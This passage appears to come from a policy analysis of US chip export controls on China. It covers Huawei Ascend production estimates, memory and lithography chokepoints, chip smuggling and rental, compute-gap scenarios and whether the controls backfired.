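- For 2024, Epoch AI cites reports of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. About a million Nvidia chips went to China legally that year, most of them weakened to comply with American rules.
- For 2025, Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 Ascends of all types. An analysis from CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, had used the same number as a deliberately aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate at the time.
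- For 2026, Epoch AI's median is 1.5 million, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. CFR's aggressive assumption was two million.

Huawei's plans for 2026 looked smaller a year earlier. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's main AI chips now contain two processor dies each, so counting each die as a chip would roughly double the number of chips Huawei had planned.

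Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. But if the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits how fast it can run a finished AI model.

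Training a new model is harder on Huawei's chips, partly because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A Chinese analyst whom Tao quotes thinks chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon can already handle many tasks that involve running existing models.

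Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will link 8,192 Ascend chips, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. Nvidia's chips can all communicate at full speed within the rack, but data in Huawei's system passes through several layers of shared connections. Its performance will therefore depend much more on how well the software places related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well this works.

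Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output, measured as chip speed multiplied by quantity, at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the same research, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Many of the Ascends in the 2025 total were not really Chinese-made. In 2024 Huawei got around the export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. Sophgo can no longer use TSMC because the United States has since put it on the Entity List. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

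No exact count of the TSMC dies is public, but the price allows a rough one. At the $10,000 a wafer that Gregory Allen assumed for 7 nm production, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, and about 63 percent of them would work at the defect rate that Patel and colleagues' figures imply for TSMC:

50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 0.63 ≈ 2.5 million working dies

Epoch AI estimates that between late 2024 and the end of 2025 Huawei made 300,000 910Bs, with one processor die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies. The TSMC stock could have supplied all of them, so Huawei's output in 2025 is very weak evidence of what SMIC could make. SMIC did make some of the dies, so Huawei probably carried part of the TSMC stock into 2026.

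When Huawei had to rely more on SMIC, it made its processor dies smaller. The two in the Ascend 950 measure about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield. It counts a 950 as half an H100 and the older 910C as about 0.8 of one. This slightly understates the 950, which was built for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers; the 910C can't process 8-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI scored it on 16-bit ones. Even so, Huawei's chip count rose faster in 2026 than its computing power.

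### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies linked by tiny vertical connections and placed beside the processor. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer, including its connections, had a 95 percent chance of working, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks would work and 54 percent of twelve-layer ones. A company that makes good ordinary DRAM might therefore still produce very little usable HBM.

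Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80 percent of them and expects the stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year divide as follows:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
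| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The rows with Chinese memory add up to 990,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Three-quarters of these chips don't use HBM. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic.

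The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain part of the estimate. They depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. *Innovation under Pressure* is more cautious and expects mostly older generations of HBM from CXMT in 2026. It warns that forecasters often mistake DRAM capacity for finished stacks that a customer has tested and accepted. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Huawei says it designs its own HBM (Fortune, 2025), but another company could still manufacture it. If Downing is right, the number of Ascends may be closer to 750,000 than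 to 990,000.

### Memory or processors?

Liang and Li (July 2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC rather than memory as the main limit, because its 7 nm lines cannot serve all the Chinese companies that design AI chips. *Innovation under Pressure* gives an upper limit of three million AI chips a year, citing an analyst who multiplied 100,000 wafers by 30 good dies per wafer, but the article expects that wafer capacity for a single month. A full year at that rate would yield 36 million good dies, so processor capacity sets a far higher limit than three million.

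A similar calculation shows how little of SMIC's capacity Huawei's AI chips need. A wafer holds about 143 dies of the 950's size. At a yield of 30 percent, which Morgan Stanley had expected for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, 43 of them work, enough for 21 chips. Epoch AI's total of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would then take:

1,070,000 chips ÷ 21 chips per wafer ≈ 51,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month

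That is less than a tenth of even the lowest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. A yield of 10 percent would raise the number to about 12,500 wafers a month, which SMIC could still manage. Phones probably use more wafers, since making 60 million Kirin 9030s a year at a 50 percent yield would take about 24,000 a month.

The calculation supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei's main shortage is memory. Smaller companies can still be short of processors, because the government has pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity. Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and others on the American blacklist can't go to TSMC and get a limited share of SMIC's remaining advanced capacity. SMIC can also choose its customers. In the second quarter of 2026, its factories were running at 93.7 percent of capacity and it was raising prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

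Other Chinese companies add only modestly to Huawei's total. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its best AI chips, said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000. If Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the rest of the industry would add the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in 2026.

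Demand for advanced chips in China is growing faster than any Chinese chipmaker can meet it. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between the computing power China wants and what it can get. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its next Ascend chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

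### What counts as self-sufficiency?

The 16.7 percent for 2021 that commentators often set beside China's target of 70 percent by 2025 comes from the market research firm IC Insights. In IC Insights' *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026*, the firm divided the value of chips made in China by the value of all the chips China bought:

$31.2 billion ÷ $186.5 billion = 16.7 percent

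This figure counts every fab in China, including those that belong to Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Intel. Chinese-owned companies made only $12.3 billion of the chips, or 6.6 percent of the market. The lower figure is a better measure of China's independence, because in a crisis it could lose access to foreign-owned fabs, or at least to the parts and engineers that keep them running.

CSIS puts the share at about 30 percent for 2025, less than half the target. It does not explain how it calculated this figure, so the rise from 16.7 percent may be partly due to a change of method. IC Insights had forecast 21.2 percent for 2026, so if the two figures are comparable, China passed that mark early. CSIS says the gains have been clearest in older chips, where China now has about half of the world's capacity.

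The share of its chips that a country makes itself can differ greatly depending on whether chips are counted by number or by value. Suppose a country makes a thousand simple chips at $1 each and imports ten processors at $500 each. It makes 99 percent of its chips by number but only 17 percent by value.

Even a count by value depends on which price is used, because SMIC sells wafers and Huawei sells finished chips. Using the yield above and Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 a chip, a wafer that costs Huawei perhaps $14,500 could become more than $400,000 of Ascends, though that price also covers memory and packaging. China's AI chips would hardly show up in a total of foundries' sales, but they would look very important in a total based on the prices of finished chips. Chinese production also includes exports, which don't necessarily meet any Chinese demand. About 9 percent of SMIC's sales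 in the third quarter of 2026 went to customers outside China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

The figures for AI chips alone are higher. TrendForce, which CSIS cites, expected Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of 90 percent. These are shares of what Chinese customers manage to buy, so they can rise without China making more chips. If customers buy a million Chinese chips and a million from Nvidia, and Nvidia's sales then stop, the Chinese share rises from 50 to 100 percent with no increase in Chinese production. With shipments of Nvidia's H200 halted in late 2026, a rising share could partly reflect a smaller market.

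Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a new goal of roughly 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. *Innovation under Pressure* considers this attainable in some areas but not all.

### Sheehan's timetable, four years on

Matt Sheehan forecast that the controls would have a "truly devastating" effect in the first one to three years, a period that ended in October 2025. He was too pessimistic about manufacturing. SMIC made tens of millions of 7 nm phone processors and then moved to N+3, rather than falling back on older generations of chips. Chinese AI companies also kept some access to good chips, because Nvidia continued to sell them weakened ones.

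China's record in making AI chips fits Sheehan's forecast better than it first appears to. Huawei's output grew quickly up to 2025, but it relied on dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. Sheehan had expected stockpiles to reduce the controls' impact at first, but he could hardly have known that Huawei would be able to add to them for two more years, because of a gap in enforcement at TSMC and because Washington did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. China's ability to make AI chips without these parts is only now being tested, in the first year or so of the second period in his forecast.

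Sheehan forecast that in years four to ten the controls would have deep effects, which new sources of tools and parts would begin to ease. That fits 2026 well so far. Huawei is short of memory and its chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, while SMIC is expanding with Chinese and Japanese machines. Sheehan expected the new supplies to come mainly from foreign companies, but Huawei is counting on CXMT, a Chinese company, for memory.

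## Which supplies can the United States and its allies still withhold from China?

In late 2026 no Chinese fab was making chips with EUV, and SMIC's best production lines still ran on DUV machines from ASML. Chinese toolmakers had come much further in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography. Washington had forbidden sales of Nvidia's best chips for four years, but Chinese companies got them in large numbers from smugglers or rented them in other countries.

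The table shows the state of each chokepoint. A chokepoint has held if China can't get useful quantities of the item and can't manage well without it. It has broken if Chinese companies no longer need a foreign supplier.

| Supply | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | Held: Chinese engineers have built prototypes, but no fab produces chips with them |
| DUV machines | Mostly held: fabs are testing a Chinese machine but rely on ASML |
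| Spare parts for DUV machines | Hardly tested, because Chinese fabs have kept their machines running |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Broken for many older chips, weakened for advanced ones |
| Lenses and light sources | Mostly held, with some leakage |
| Design software | Weakened: American firms dominate, but users can pirate it |
| Finished AI chips | Badly weakened by smuggling and rental, at least until November 2026 |

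### Lithography machines

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine combines a bright light source with very accurate mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

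That month a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a light source with just over 15 watts of power and 90 percent Chinese components. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Printing a pattern takes a fixed amount of light, so with the same optics a 15-watt source would need about 17 times as long for each exposure. Langdao needs another three to five years to bring its source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That would be late 2029 at the earliest, and the light source is only one part of the machine. Unless the Shenzhen team is well ahead, the 87 percent chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to Chinese EUV production before 2033 looks high.

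The lack of EUV hurts China most in AI chips, the area Washington was targeting. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) calls SMIC's N+3 process good enough for phone processors but not viable for large data-centre chips. The limits of DUV and the newness of the process would keep yields too low.

China is closer to a substitute for foreign DUV machines. In September 2025 SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a small Shanghai company. The machine could print 28 nm chips in single exposures and reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, according to heise online's *7 nanometers*. It would let SMIC replace some ASML machines, but not print finer features than it already can.

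A year later, Chinese fabs were still testing Yuliangsheng's machines on simpler chips than the AI processors they are ultimately meant to make. *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (TrendForce, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, gives the company's target as 12 machines by the end of 2026. In July, Reuters had reported a lower target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It attributed the work to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's older lithography company. The two reports may describe overlapping efforts.

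If 12 of these machines ran as fast as Patel and colleagues assumed ASML's do, they could handle about 24,000 wafers a month on SMIC's 7 nm process, roughly half the lowest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. A first batch is unlikely to run that fast, though. Chinese media reports compare the technology to an ASML model introduced in 2008, according to All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year*.

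Some of the prototypes also rely on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that also makes ASML's lenses. Zeiss told the *Financial Times* that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. Two companies dominate the supply of DUV light sources: Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML. Building the machine in Shanghai has so far shifted part of China's dependence from ASML to ASML's suppliers. Huawei's investment arm has invested in Chinese makers of both lenses and light sources to end that dependence.

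Huawei's wider role may matter more than any single machine. A prototype is useless until a fab agrees to debug it on a real production line, and Chinese chipmakers had long avoided doing so. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, quotes Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, as saying that Huawei now plays "a project management role in China's DUV push". Huawei funds the suppliers, helps get their machines into fabs such as SMIC's and tests them on its own lines. Matt Sheehan expected a ban to force this sort of cooperation, and four years later that cooperation extends to the hardest kind of chipmaking equipment to build.

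China still buys from ASML, accounting for 19 percent of the company's system sales in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 percent in the second, so the allies still have a good deal of lithography equipment to withhold.

The United States and its allies could also withhold parts and servicing for the machines China already owns. This might be the quickest way to cut Chinese output, since DUV machines need regular replacement parts. Fabs don't publish how many parts they have in stock, so outsiders cannot say how long SMIC could keep its machines running without new deliveries. Its factories were running near full capacity in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests it was not seriously short of parts by then.

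### Etching, deposition and the 80 percent claim

Chinese toolmakers do best at the steps before and after lithography, such as etching and cleaning. Noon (2024) reports in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China* that AMEC could make some etching tools for 5 nm production and had sold tools to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. ACM Research, which makes cleaning machines, had reportedly sold to SK Hynix and Intel. These sales are better evidence of quality than sales to SMIC, because TSMC and Intel can buy from anyone. A Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* found that the controls had thwarted China's production of the most advanced chips but sped up the replacement of foreign technology almost everywhere else.

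How much of their equipment Chinese fabs buy at home is less certain. Gregory Allen put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 8.5 percent in 2020 and 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Noon cites estimates that their share of sales to Chinese foundries rose from 21 percent in 2021 to 47 percent in the first eight months of 2023, mostly in tools for older chips.

The 47 percent is almost certainly too high as a share of all spending. China's ten largest toolmakers earned $2.2 billion in the first half of 2023, or about $0.37 billion a month. In June and July of that year China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, or $2.5 billion a month:

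0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 2.5) ≈ 13 percent

Chinese fabs rushed to import machines that summer, before new Japanese and Dutch restrictions took effect. But even at the previous summer's rate of imports, the Chinese share would have been only about 20 percent. The higher figure probably covers only part of the market, such as contracts that foundries put out to public tender. Chinese toolmakers gained ground after 2022, but these figures cannot show how much of the gain came from the October rules.

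Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, and that officials relaxed the rule for advanced production lines because Chinese tools were not always available. The report casts doubt on a claim made in early 2024 by the head of a leading Chinese toolmaker, who said that by the end of that year domestic tools could replace 80 percent of the chipmaking equipment China imports. If they could, officials would hardly have set the minimum at half or made exceptions.

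The claim is more believable if it is about older chips, or about how many types of tool at least one Chinese company offers. Even then, an advanced fab would need foreign suppliers. A fab that can buy 80 percent of its machines in China still cannot make chips without the other 20 percent, which includes lithography machines.

Beijing's rule ordering companies to buy domestic machines can also give Chinese toolmakers some of the learning they would gain from a foreign ban. CSIS attributes their growing share to public investment and government procurement mandates, as well as to buyers' fear of losing foreign supplies. American controls created much of that fear.

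In September 2026, TechRadar published an article under the widely shared headline *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. It was based on a *South China Morning Post* report of research by Morgan Stanley, whose analysts had looked at 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 was working on a technology that China has trouble getting from abroad, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close ties to the chip industry.

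Morgan Stanley counted companies that were trying to remove chokepoints but did not measure whether they succeeded. Its count is good evidence that Chinese effort has increased, but it does not support TechRadar's suggestion that China might no longer need American hardware. Huawei's shortage of memory and the scale of smuggling suggest that China still needs it.

### Parts, materials and design software

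Allen expected a lack of foreign components to stop Chinese toolmakers from catching up. Yuliangsheng's use of German lenses supports his view, but for years the controls on components had large gaps. In April 2024, Noon complained that Americans could still invest in most Chinese toolmakers and sell them technology and know-how. Goldman Sachs, for example, had invested in AMEC. Noon rejected the objection that tighter rules would push China towards self-reliance, arguing that China was already pursuing it as hard as it could. The United States blacklisted many of these toolmakers in December 2024.

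Japan could cut off China's supply of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers. Fabs use it up every day, whereas a lithography machine lasts for years. Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints* reported in 2024 that Japanese companies dominated the advanced grades and that even fabs in Taiwan and South Korea depended on them. Chinese companies made resists for simpler chips, such as those in cars.

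American firms still dominated chip design software as well. The three leading suppliers held 90 percent of the Chinese market in 2024, and Chinese programs could not compete for the most complex chips. In May 2025 Washington told all three to stop selling to China. It lifted the ban in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. The software therefore still gave Washington some leverage after nearly three years of controls.

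Withholding chip-design software is among the weakest ways to stop China from designing advanced chips. A customer that loses its licence may still have a working copy, and Huawei probably used pirated American software to design its 2023 phone chip. A customer that is cut off mainly loses updates and the files that match the software to a foundry's newest process, but SMIC can supply such files for its own processes.

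### Have foreign firms designed out American parts?

Sheehan also predicted that foreign companies would redesign their products to escape American law. There is good evidence that foreign suppliers have replaced American ones, which requires no redesign if they already make products that American law does not reach. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement 2026) summarises a European Commission study of the restrictions that began in 2020. The study found that American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent and that suppliers in other countries made up for the loss.

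American exporters describe the same problem. The US-China Business Council, which represents companies that trade with China, surveyed its members in August 2026. Among firms with products stuck in licensing, 82 percent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). These firms want faster licences, so they have a reason to stress the danger of losing orders. Many of the delayed goods are also not advanced chips or chipmaking tools.

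There is much less evidence of redesign. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) warned that foreign sellers would design out American technology, but its main example was Huawei, which stopped using Qualcomm's processors in its phones. The change was expected to reduce Qualcomm's 2024 sales by 60 million chips. In that case a Chinese customer replaced an American supplier, which is a loss for the United States but a different one from the loss Sheehan described. Clear public cases of a Japanese or European toolmaker rebuilding an advanced machine to escape American law are hard to find.

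After Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own restrictions, their toolmakers had less to gain from removing American parts, because their own governments could still block sales to China. Sheehan expected the change in years four to ten, a period that began only in October 2026, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

### The H20 and H200 as a test of leverage

People who wanted to preserve American leverage, such as Paul Scharre, assumed that Chinese companies would keep depending on American chips if Washington let them buy them. The Trump administration tested part of that assumption when it approved sales to China of the H20 in August 2025 and the more powerful H200 in January 2026.

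Beijing began to discourage purchases before the H20 deal was complete. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor". In August Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the licence requirement took effect, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

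China found the H200 harder to refuse. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had been told to block it, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for a few large companies. When shipments of the H200 and related chips stopped late in the year, a Chinese analyst told Tao that firms that had planned to run finished models on the H200 would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

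Chinese companies clearly still wanted American chips more than three years after the October 2022 rules, so a threat to cut off the H200 would still have hurt. This counts against the forecast that the rules would soon use up all of Washington's leverage.

But Scharre's side of the argument also required that sales keep China dependent, and Beijing was able to prevent this. It refused the weaker chip, which Chinese companies could do without, and rationed the better one. It could accept as many American chips as its AI companies badly needed while reserving much of the market for Huawei. The earlier toy calculation about learning assumed that customers choose the cheaper product, but in China the government can make that choice for them.

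Defenders of the ban can therefore say that continued sales would never have kept China dependent. Critics can answer that the ban caused Beijing's distrust, and that Beijing might not have interfered with companies' chip purchases if Washington had kept selling. Events in 2025 and 2026 cannot settle this, because China had already experienced the restrictions on Huawei and the October 2022 rules. The H20 is also a poor test, since it was much weaker than the chips American companies could buy.

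Electric cars offer slightly better support for defenders of the controls. The United States did not ban Tesla from building cars in China, and free trade did not keep China dependent in that industry. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how Tesla helped Chinese suppliers grow in scale and skill, and how those suppliers now serve its rivals. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly moved to Chinese competitors. The analogy is imperfect because Tesla built a factory in China and trained people to run it, whereas a company that buys a finished Nvidia chip learns little about how to make one.

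### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's restricted chips also reached China without permission. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth ended up there. If an H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts, that would be enough power for about 1.1 million of them:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1,070,000 chips

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true figure in H100 equivalents is probably higher. By comparison, Epoch AI put Huawei's entire 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents. The smuggled chips arrived over more than one year, but smuggling was clearly a major source of China's computing power.

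Trade statistics give some public support for the estimate. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records a server's destination, while China records its country of origin, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's figures for this trade but not in Taiwan's. Many of these servers are ordinary and need no licence. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that many contained AI chips. They put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

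Renting computing power was simpler and, until November 2026, mostly legal. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation discussed in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh 2026), huge data centres in Malaysia became one of the main sources of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh points out that Washington had largely chosen this system.

The Commerce Department restricted such rental in its rule of 16 November 2026. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries where officials saw a high risk of diversion, and tightened limits on Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries. A week later the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian organisations. China's commerce ministry said the rule interfered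 with normal trade.

The first effects came quickly, as Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, so that route apparently stayed open.

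### How large could the compute gap become?

The compute gap is the ratio of the AI computing power available to American firms to that available to Chinese firms. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm published on 2 December 2026, estimates how it might change under two policies. In the transactional one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the strict one, Washington enforces the limits on rental, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. After that, the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make. These are the gaps for 2030:

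| American policy | Chinese output grows slowly | Chinese output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of the backfire argument, made by Jensen Huang and others, that strict controls speed up Chinese production. Even if strict controls guaranteed fast growth and a transactional policy guaranteed slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. If strict controls raise the chance of fast growth by less than 100 percentage points, they leave the United States with a larger expected lead in 2030 than a transactional policy would.

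Both policies would leave a gap of 5 times, but under the transactional policy much of China's computing power would sit in data centres run by American companies, which could monitor it or switch it off. Under the strict policy, it would mostly come from Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Someone who cares about compute governance could reasonably prefer the transactional policy. The Chinese chip industry would also continue to grow after 2030.

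The strict scenario assumes that enforcement works, but it failed in the four years after October 2022. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, and that Beijing will pursue self-reliance regardless.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the gap very differently because it compares the AI computing power each country gains in one year, while Rhodium counts everything Chinese firms can use, including chips they already have. The institute calculated that with a complete ban and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newest chip, the ratio would fall below 4. If it allowed sales of all comparable American chips, China could obtain slightly more than the United States.

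### Why are Chinese AI models so close behind?

With several times less computing power, Chinese companies might be expected to lag far behind in AI itself. The computing power behind notable models has doubled about every six months. If nothing else mattered, and both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training run, the delay would be:

months behind = 6 × log₂(compute gap)

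A gap of 6 times would put China about 15 months behind, and a gap of 12 times about 21 months.

The measured gap is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In August, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models but far behind in chips and cloud computing (*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, 2026).

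Part of the explanation is that a follower needs less computing power than a leader to reach the same level, because algorithms improve and the leader has already shown what works. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Public comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released. They also show little about how many people each country's companies can serve, which depends directly on chips.

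The small gap is therefore evidence against the most optimistic expectations for the controls, but it comes from years when Chinese companies could smuggle or rent the chips they were forbidden to buy. In November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved against smuggling, rental and distillation at once. In the formula, each doubling of the compute gap adds six months to the delay, so one doubling would raise Raschka's figure from three months to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports nine months as its upper figure, though the agreement may be a coincidence. If the gap stays near three months through 2027 while Washington enforces its rules, that would be much stronger evidence that withholding chips does little to hold back Chinese AI.

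## Did the controls cause China's progress, or would it have happened anyway?

China makes better chips in 2026 than it did in 2022, but that alone doesn't show that the October 2022 controls backfired. A backfire in capability means that China got further than it would have without the rules:

effect of the rules = China's progress with the rules − China's progress without them

Outsiders can estimate, with difficulty, how much progress China has made under the controls. Nobody can observe how much it would have made without them, so every answer about whether the controls caused that progress rests on an assumption about what China would otherwise have done.

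The answer also depends on whether one imagines China's progress without the October rules or without any American restrictions since 2018. The earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC would have remained in the first case, while Beijing would have had much less reason to fear being cut off in the second. Someone can therefore blame American export controls for much of China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips and still think the October rules added little to it.

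### China's plans before October 2022

China's central government launched a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, with $21 billion in 2014. In 2015 it introduced its Made in China 2025 plan, with a technical roadmap for largely replacing imports in key industries with Chinese products by 2025.

Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that the decisive moment for Chinese chip strategy came in April 2018, when the US government cut ZTE off from American chips. ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had pleaded guilty to selling equipment containing American chips to Iran, paid a $1.2 billion fine and then broken the terms of its settlement. It could not replace the American chips because many of them are written into international telecoms standards. Within months ZTE went from rapid growth to the edge of bankruptcy,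 and it survived only because President Trump intervened at Xi Jinping's request.

Allen offers evidence that this changed Chinese thinking. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, seven of them in chips. That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told legislators that China had to learn from the "disaster" and stop relying on imported core components. Chinese companies began using state money to stockpile chips and machines, so far beyond their needs that foreign chip executives called it "non-market demand". The Big Fund received another $35 billion in 2019, and local governments set up 15 funds worth $25 billion. In July 2020 the State Council exempted some chip companies from taxes for up to ten years. State support also shifted from the most profitable products to those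 China could not make for itself.

A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology "was already an eleven" before the October rules. If that were literally true, the rules could not have increased Chinese effort. The official had an interest in believing it, because it made the rules look less likely to backfire. Still, the timing supports the general point that China was already pursuing self-reliance, which Allen repeated in a later analysis of the equipment industry. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, likewise describes self-reliance as Communist Party doctrine that predates the chip controls.

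But the ZTE case also supports the critics. The ban was itself an American export control, and according to Allen, it turned a long-term economic goal into an urgent matter of national security. Restrictions can evidently provoke the reaction that critics of the October rules predicted, but most of that reaction seems to have come four years before those rules.

China would also have made progress if American companies had kept selling to it. The Congressional Research Service notes that before 2018, American rules let firms throughout the supply chain sell a range of products and services to China. These sales earned money for American companies and helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

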